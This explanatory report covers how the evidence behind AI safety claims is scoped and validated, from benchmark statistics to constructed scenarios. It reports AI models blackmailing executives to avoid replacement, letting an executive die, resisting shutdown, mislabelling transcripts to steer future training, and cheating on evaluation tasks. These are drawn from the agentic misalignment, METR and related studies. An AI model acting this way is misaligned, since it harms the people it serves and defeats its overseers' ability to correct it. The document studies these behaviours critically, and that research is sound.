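# Matching AI Safety Claims to the Evidence Behind Them

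## What it means to scope a safety claim

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system behaves acceptably in some respect, or that some danger from it is small enough to accept. Developers make many of these claims in system cards, which they publish with a new model to report its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. The scope of a claim is the range of systems, versions, safeguards, conditions and uses it applies to, and scoping a claim means stating that range. No set of tests covers everything people will do with a model, so whoever makes the claim has to decide how far beyond the tested cases it can apply.

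### A clean result from 300 tests

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful replies. This result puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate, but it doesn't show that the model never gives harmful replies. A model that fails once in every 500 requests would still get through 300 of them without a failure more than half the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so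 for 300 tests it is about 1%.

The true rate of harmful replies could be zero, but it could also be 1%. At that rate, a million conversations, each containing one such request, would produce 10,000 harmful replies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to turn test results into expected incidents.

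Researchers who study the side effects of drugs have relied on the rule for decades. When a trial report states that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, applies the same reasoning to AI. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, and if it gives none to 2,100, the bound is 0.14%. Small test sets are therefore adequate for detecting common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. Reaching the same threshold takes 2,995 prompts for a model that fails once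 in 1,000, and almost 300,000 for one that fails once in 100,000.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but prompts in real test sets are often variants of one another. If the developer produced the 300 requests by writing ten variants of each of 30 templates, a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others from the same template. Even a weak correlation among those variants (0.1, on a scale where 1 means they always succeed or fail together) reduces the information in 300 prompts to that of roughly 158 independent ones.

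A bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the model fails only late in long conversations, and each of the 300 tests is a single message. The failure rate in the tests is then zero, while the rate among real users depends on how many of them have long conversations. In Kaur's formal version of this point, a clean result limits the failure rate only on inputs chosen the way the testers chose them. It puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment, because the failures could all occur on inputs that the tests almost never include and users send constantly. Anyone who applies the result to deployment has to assume a link between the two sets of inputs and defend it.

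Some evidence suggests that the link between safety test prompts and what people actually ask chatbots is weak. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, those queries were ordinary traffic, while the test sets imitate attackers and may be much closer to what attackers actually send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

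### The parts of a scoped claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a scope statement from authors, along with three tiers of disclosure for the underlying materials. The statement would name the system version, the test environment, the components that were running and the remaining uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), adds the purpose of the test, a precise definition of what is measured and, where the purpose calls for it, a baseline.

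The overbroad claim "Testing shows that our model does not give harmful replies" is corrected one part at a time in the table. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the scoped claim. The developer and the figures are invented.

| Part | What the broad sentence leaves open | Scoped wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, and which build of it | "Version 2.1, in the build of 4 May, |
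| State of the safeguards | Whether filters around the model were running | with its refusal training in place and the separate input and output filters off, |
| Behaviour measured | What counts as harmful, and who decides | gave no reply that two chemists considered usable instructions for making a weapon |
| Test conditions | What the testers sent, and how often | in answer to 300 independently written English requests, one attempt each, with no follow-up. |
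| Comparison | Better or worse than what | Version 2.0 gave six such replies to the same requests. |
| Uncertainty | How far off the figure could be | The true rate on requests of this kind could be as high as 1% (95% upper bound), and we have no estimate for customers' conversations. |
| Decision | What the developer wants to do with the result | We rely on this result to open a trial with 200 vetted users, and not for general release." |

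The scoped version is less quotable, and several of its parts take more care than they seem to. The safeguards active during a test can make the result look better or worse than what users will encounter. Testers sometimes relax a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and the result then describes a system that nobody outside the company can use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a made-up scope statement for such a test. It describes a launch candidate with relaxed refusals and no other safeguards, tested offline without agent tools, and it includes the caveat that nobody had estimated the error rate of the model that graded the answers.

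When a safety claim describes how often a behaviour occurs, the unit of counting matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, but Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. The share of bad responses is the figure relevant to deployment, because users receive individual responses. The claim should also include the number of attempts, because language models answer with some randomness. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate of one small model started near zero and climbed as the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly.

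A claim that a model is safer than the last version often takes far more data to support than a claim that its failure rate is below a given limit, such as 1%. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate.

The decision that a safety claim informs determines how much evidence is enough. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who must judge whether a model fails at some worrying rate or at half that rate. The regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. To accept the lower rate, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure if the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The same 300 tests might reasonably justify a small supervised trial but fall far short of justifying a public launch.

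### Kinds of claim, kinds of validity

A descriptive claim reports a measurement, such as "the model refused 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench." A normative claim states that a system is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately safeguarded, such as "the model is fit for release." Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a claim as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy advice uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. By that standard the same number can be descriptive or normative, and they class HarmBench pass rates as normative. Judging from a pass rate that a model is safe enough requires a view on how many failures are too many, which a test can't provide.

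An existence claim is that a behaviour can occur under stated conditions, as when a model playing a stock trader acts on an insider tip and then hides this from its manager. One reproducible case is enough to establish it, and no number of tests in which the behaviour fails to appear can refute it. A prevalence claim is about how often the behaviour occurs in a defined population of uses, for instance in one in 10,000 sessions with a company's trading assistant, so establishing it also requires knowing how many sessions were examined. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researchers who ran the stock trader experiment, who call their result "an existence proof" and decline to estimate how likely the behaviour is in practice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that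 its developers or users did not intend) in general, which do not measure how common scheming is in real use or whether it is growing.

Three kinds of validity describe how a result can fail to support a claim.

- Internal validity is whether the cause the study names produced the result, and not a flaw in the set-up. A high score on a coding test lacks it if the model found a file of solutions that someone had left in the test environment.
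- External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions in which the researchers obtained it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, give the example of Llama 3, which Meta tested for compliance with harmful requests without allowing for users who cheaply strip out its safeguards by further training.
- Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is named after. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks whether solving mathematical olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning, and only those.

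Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates the two, which seems better because either can fail without the other. For example, the 300 requests could be a perfect sample of what users send, and the grader could still pass every reply that opens with an apology and then gives the recipe.

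Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, or acts as if it does. It mainly threatens external validity, the extent to which test results carry over to real use, because real messages are unlikely to contain the cues that reveal a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may react to these cues without mentioning them, so a transcript with no sign of awareness is only weak evidence that the cues didn't affect its behaviour.

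### Evidence tiers

An evidence tier is a measure of how close a test comes to real use. From the furthest to the closest:

1. Fixed test sets, or benchmarks, in which every model gets the same prompts and usually an automatic score.
2. Constructed scenarios, in which researchers invent a situation and watch what the model does. Experiments on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, belong here too.
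3. Pilots and randomised trials, in which people work with the system on tasks that the researchers set.
4. Deployment simulations, in which a developer replays the openings of past user conversations with an unreleased model.
5. Measurements on deployed systems, from real conversations and from reports of incidents.

Experiments on a model's internals have no fixed place in this order. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. Researchers can train one on a few hundred laboratory sentences and then run it on live traffic.

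Different levels of testing can give different results for the same product. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot with three levels: a short list of fixed prompts, red teaming (people trying to make the application break its rules) and field testing (people using the application for an everyday task). It scored risk out of 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The order was reversed for an application that was supposed to discuss television series without spoilers, which scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. The fixed lists had only eight prompts for meals and three for television, so the scores deserve little weight. Still, the results don't support assuming that real use is always less risky than a test, or always more.

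The order also doesn't rank quality, since a controlled test can isolate a cause that field data usually cannot. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. The model frequently switched to the hinted answer, and because the hint was the only difference, the researchers could attribute the switch to it. Researchers can rarely do this with logs of real conversations, because people who include a hint probably ask different questions from people who don't, and nobody knows what the model would have answered without the hint.

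Field measurements also miss rare events that a stress test finds. If a red team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten, a failed attempt raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. On Kaur's figures, a fixed test set needs about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as far between a model that fails once in 1,000 times and one that fails half as often. The red team's success rates are illustrative, and laboratories almost never publish real ones.

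*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to answer a given query harmfully by sampling replies from an unsafe version that no user will ever talk to. The researchers create this version by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies often. They weight each reply by the probability of the original model writing it divided by the probability of the unsafe version writing it. The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, is the estimate, and it takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to give harmful replies. But the estimate covers one query at a time. To turn it into an expected number of harmful replies, a developer has to know how often people send that query, which it can only learn from real use.

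## Benchmarks and other fixed test sets

Researchers run a model on a benchmark's fixed set of tasks and treat the score as evidence about a broader property, such as reasoning ability or harmlessness. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. Researchers score a model by whether its answers exactly match the correct ones, and use the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

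### From a score to a property

A benchmark score supports a claim about a model's properties only if several assumptions hold. For example, a hypothetical harmlessness benchmark might consist of 200 requests for dangerous information, and a model that refuses 190 of them would score 95%.

Whether this makes the model harmless depends on what "harmless" means. It could mean refusing dangerous requests, but it could also mean giving sound advice to someone in a mental health crisis, which none of the 200 requests tests. If the designers don't say which they mean, readers will use their own definitions and draw different conclusions from the same 95%. The requests also have to represent the much larger set of requests that the definition covers. If the designers took them from an old list because it was easy to get, the test may have dozens of questions about explosives and none about fraud.

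The scoring rule can also introduce errors. A program that looks for the words "I can't help with that" will record a failure when a model declines in another way, such as by explaining why the request is dangerous. Chance affects the results too. With 200 requests, the margin of error on this score is about three percentage points either way, so another model that scores 97% may be no safer. NIST has published a statistical method that often estimates this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrated it on 22 models and three common benchmarks.

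### A review of 445 benchmarks

All of these weaknesses are common in published work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about how the designers had defined the property, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and defended their claims.

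Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so only about four papers in ten had a widely accepted definition. Harmlessness is one of the review's examples of a property with no agreed definition.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks their designers had constructed. The designers took all their material from readily available data for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of it for another 27.0%. (The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using such data with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

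Exact matching provided at least part of the scoring for 81.3% of the benchmarks. It works well for arithmetic but poorly for open-ended answers, where two correct replies can share hardly any words. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, because checking whether a paper contains a statistical test is fairly easy, while deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is good evidence about academic benchmarks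 but weaker evidence about the private test sets reported in many system cards.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should:

- define the property and state what the definition excludes;
- separate it from other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range the property covers;
- explain the limits of any data they reuse;
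- check whether models have already seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private;
- report sample sizes and uncertainty;
- study the errors that models make;
- argue explicitly that the benchmark measures the property.

Bean and colleagues then apply this list to GSM8K. They find the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, but are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some of the original questions were in their training data.

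### Starting from the claim

The GSM8K example shows why it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid without naming a claim. *Measurement to Meaning* turns this into a method. An evaluator writes down the claim and what the test measured, then works out which kinds of validity are needed to support the claim from that measurement. The kinds needed depend largely on whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which is abstract and cannot be measured directly.

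Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad problems correctly, and someone claims that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Textbook accuracy is a criterion, so the claim mainly needs criterion validity, which is evidence that scores on one test predict results on another. Researchers could collect this evidence by giving several models both sets of questions. A reliable correlation between the scores would be enough, even without a theory of mathematical reasoning.

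Someone else might claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. This claim is about a construct, so it needs construct validity, which *Measurement to Meaning* divides into three parts. The test should reflect the different skills that make up mathematical reasoning, its scores should agree with other measures of reasoning, and they should not simply track something else, such as memory of published solutions. Both claims also need external validity, and the problems must cover the relevant material (content validity).

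Developers often make the larger of these leaps. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by some of the same researchers, discusses GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence for the "graduate-level reasoning" that Anthropic has claimed for Claude.

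The same steps work for a safety score. If a model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set, a developer could use that number to support at least three claims.

| Claim | What the claim is about | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses most requests like these." | The quantity that the test measured | The requests cover the kinds of harm in question, and the rate holds for other wordings and languages |
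| "The model will refuse most harmful requests from our customers." | A different measurable quantity | In addition, refusal rates on this test have predicted refusal rates in real use for earlier models |
| "The model is harmless." | An abstract property | In addition, the score agrees with other measures of harm, and doesn't just reflect a habit of refusing |

The last condition is easy to overlook. A model that refuses every request would score 100%, and so would a broken one that always returns the same apology. To tell these apart from a model that recognises danger, a developer could add harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *Measurement to Meaning* also covers consequential validity, the effects of using the test. For example, training a model to raise its refusal rate may produce one that won't tell a nurse what counts as an overdose.

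The method is incomplete where safety claims most need it, in arguing from a test to a construct. That step requires an account of how the construct relates to other abilities and to things researchers can observe. Psychologists have spent decades building such accounts for human intelligence, but *Measurement to Meaning* acknowledges that none exists for AI. Without one, the claim in the table's bottom row lacks a firm basis, however good the test set is.

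### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers also use test scores to claim that one system is safer than another. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which testers got the system to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often can't support such comparisons. A comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

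They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Yet they found a published study that did something similar with two methods of attacking the same model, reporting success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the researchers had generated 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising one, while for the other they had judged a single reply. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts produce at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

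The number of attempts testers allow can determine which of two systems looks safer, even when both systems get the same number. In an invented example, System A always complies with 20 out of 100 requests and never with the other 80. System B has a 5% chance of complying with each of the 100 requests every time someone makes it.

| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
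| System B | 5% | 23% | 92% |

System B is safer against people who ask once and give up, but System A is safer against someone who keeps trying. The correct ranking therefore depends on the threat, and a developer who reports only one column has chosen a threat, even if they don't state it.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, can have the same effect. Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 (harmless) to 10 (complete instructions). Out of 100 replies, System C produces 10 that score 9 and 90 that score 0. System D produces 5 that score 9, 30 vague ones that score 5, and 65 that score 0. If a score of 5 or more counts as a successful attack, the success rates are 10% for C and 35% for D, so C looks safer. If the threshold is 8, the rates are 10% and 5%, so D looks safer.

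Judges also make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one system than on another. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, a judge will on average report

(share of harmful replies it catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured compliance rates are therefore 46% and 60%, and checking the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

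The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to attack. In one experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Some requests in these tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. The set's creators had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy.

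Testers can still compare systems despite these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that they define the threat and what counts as success, make sure the rates estimate comparable quantities, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system. Their criticism doesn't apply to testers who only want to support an existence claim.

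### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can matter just as much when researchers test a single model. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it from a fixed suite of software tasks.

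GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on what it did with those attempts:

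| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have managed the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. That is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

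The confidence interval for the standard method has an upper bound of 40 hours, far below the 270-hour estimate. Such an interval does not include uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

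METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the developer's own numbers and on the new model not departing sharply from the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

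### What benchmarks are still good for

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to keep using benchmarks. Benchmarks cost less than trials that recruit people, and a developer can run the same questions on every new build to see whether a change has made the model worse. Outside researchers can repeat the test to check the result. *Measurement to Meaning* adds that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new tasks. It argues that an imperfect test can still support a narrow claim, since a poor measure of reasoning may be a good measure of something more specific.

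For safety, benchmarks have been most valuable for ruling out dangers. If a harmful project requires a certain skill, and a model fails even easy tests of that skill, the model probably can't carry out the project. The test doesn't have to resemble the project closely, as long as it's clearly easier. A high score doesn't show that the model can carry out the project, because the project may require much more than the test does. In biology, for example, a model can do well on written questions without being much help in a laboratory.

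This use fails once models pass the easy tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, scoring at or near the top. The company said these evaluations no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the level of autonomy associated with ASL-4, one of the higher tiers in its safety policy. The high scores didn't show that Opus 4.6 had reached that level either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic instead based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. They knew the model from daily work, which no benchmark can match, but a survey of the developer's own staff is neither repeatable nor independent in the way a benchmark can be.

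Harder tests can make it possible to rule out dangerous capabilities again for a while, although a low score means less if the test is as hard as the dangerous task itself. Low scores can also mislead when testers haven't elicited the model's best performance. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which the highest scores came from replies that the model rarely produced, so it could do the tasks even though it usually failed them. Someone willing to run the model many times could have found those replies. A low score is weaker evidence still if the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

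## Constructed scenarios and models trained to misbehave

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do and which requests it refuses. They provide little evidence of what an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending emails) would do if it had an opportunity to deceive the company using it. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary use, and waiting for one to cause harm would be irresponsible, so researchers construct them. They make up a company, fill an inbox with emails, give the model a job and simulated tools, and record what it does. They can also run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a real incident.

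A single run in which the model deceives the company is enough for an existence claim. A prevalence claim needs more, because the rate in real use also depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

rate in real use = sum over all situations of (share of sessions in which the situation arises) × (share of those sessions in which the model misbehaves).

A constructed scenario estimates how often a model misbehaves in one situation. Suppose it misbehaves in 96% of runs. If one real session in 1,000 resembled the scenario, there would be about 960 incidents per million sessions. If only one in 100 million did, there would be about one incident per 100 million sessions. The experiment provides no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, because the researchers chose the situation themselves, usually expecting the model to misbehave.

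### The agentic misalignment study

The best-known experiment of this kind is the agentic misalignment study, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic uses the term for an agent that pursues its own aims against the instructions of the people it works for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the main scenario, the model had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the company planned to replace the model with another AI system and that an executive was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair.

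| Model | Blackmail rate | Version of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

The 79% that Nolan calls the lowest rate is the lowest only among the five models the article lists. The three lower figures come from the news site iAfrica, which explains that Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misunderstood the prompt. The rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the gap could come from the models or from the changes to the scenario.

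Anthropic acknowledged the experiment's main limits. Its researchers had deliberately restricted the models' options to force a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer alternatives, such as raising the problem with someone. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

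With those limits attached, the strongest claim that the blackmail results support is roughly this:

- "In a fictional company where blackmail was almost the only way to avoid being replaced, five models from five developers chose it in 79% to 96% of runs, although nobody had told them to."

The results don't support either of these:

- "Leading AI models usually resort to blackmail when someone threatens to replace them." This is a prevalence claim about all such threats, including the many cases where a model has other options.
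- "The models resorted to blackmail because they wanted to survive." This is a claim about causes, and a blackmail rate alone can't establish it.

### What drives the blackmail rate

Some models wrote about their own survival before making threats, which seems to support the second of those claims. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affected the decision. They ran the blackmail scenario on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and collected 20 chains ending in blackmail from each model. They then removed individual sentences and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers also looked at continuations in which the idea never came back.

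Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference to what the models did. Sentences that set out a plan for blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was a rationalisation rather than a cause. However, the threat of replacement stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat had no effect. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

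A small change to a prompt can substantially change how often a model misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in fiction. They think a different name moved it further from the character that safety training shaped. If they are right, a measured rate reflects the wording of the scenario as well as the model, and researchers should report a range of rates across several wordings.

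### The criticism in "Lessons from a Chimp"

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and this became famous as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published this finding.

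The first parallel is a reliance on anecdotes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model claimed to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Even an existence claim should state the conditions under which the behavior occurred, but OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher suggested.

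Missing controls are a more serious problem, because they can leave researchers unable to tell misbehaviour from more ordinary behaviour. In one set of experiments, models had to solve mathematics problems and were also told to shut themselves down. Some kept working, which was taken as evidence that AI systems resist being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues propose comparing such results with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often between desserts, the shutdown experiment shows only how models handle contradictory instructions. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess because its definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones, though they accept its finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

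Summerfield and colleagues also object to language that assumes intent, such as when papers in this area describe models as "pretending" or as willing to cause harm in pursuit of their goals. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Researchers who build these scenarios reply that people who use a chatbot interact with the role, so it makes sense to describe the role's beliefs and goals. They add that deception can't be defined without referring to what the deceiver believes.

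Both points seem right, but they apply to different claims. "The model deceived its manager" is a fair description if the experiment shows that the model had the correct information and gave false information. Saying "the model wanted to protect itself" requires evidence about what caused the behaviour, and Macar and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about using the model's own account as that evidence.

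Some newer work has better controls. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another AI system had obeyed its operator. The system had refused in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt stated that they would instead use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose, the figure fell to 16.7%. With no stated consequence, it was 27.8%.

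The researchers changed only the stated use of the labels, so they could attribute the difference in results to it. This is good evidence that expected consequences can influence a model's judgement, but poor evidence that Claude models are worse judges than their competitors. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of attempts, but the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance. Other issues might have affected GPT-5.5 more.

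*SchemeArena* (2026) builds controls into a set of scenarios by varying their features one at a time. It also separates propensity (whether an agent schemes voluntarily) from capability (whether it succeeds when given guidance), a distinction that both Summerfield and colleagues and *Scheming in the wild* had called for. Its tools are still simulated, so the better controls improve internal validity but don't make the situations any more common in real life.

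### Whether an existence result justifies precautions

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that because scheming could be catastrophic, people should accept weaker evidence for it and act before it is too late. They reply that letting the stakes influence how people assess evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that unreliable work damages the whole field's credibility.

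A stronger version of the objection is that researchers should assess evidence the same way whatever the stakes, but take precautions at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. Suppose a company could prevent a $10 million incident by having a person approve every email its agent sends to outsiders, at a cost of $20,000 a year. The precaution is worth paying for if the chance of such an incident is above 0.2% a year. Anthropic's study doesn't show whether the chance is that high, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss, and a rough judgement may be enough to justify spending $20,000. Banning AI agents from the company altogether would cost far more, and justifying that would take evidence about how often they misbehave.

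An existence result can also refute a developer's claim. If a developer says its model never attempts blackmail, a single reproducible attempt disproves the claim, even if the scenario is contrived and there is no control group. Researchers who build these scenarios defend them partly for this reason, since they want to find failures that safety training missed.

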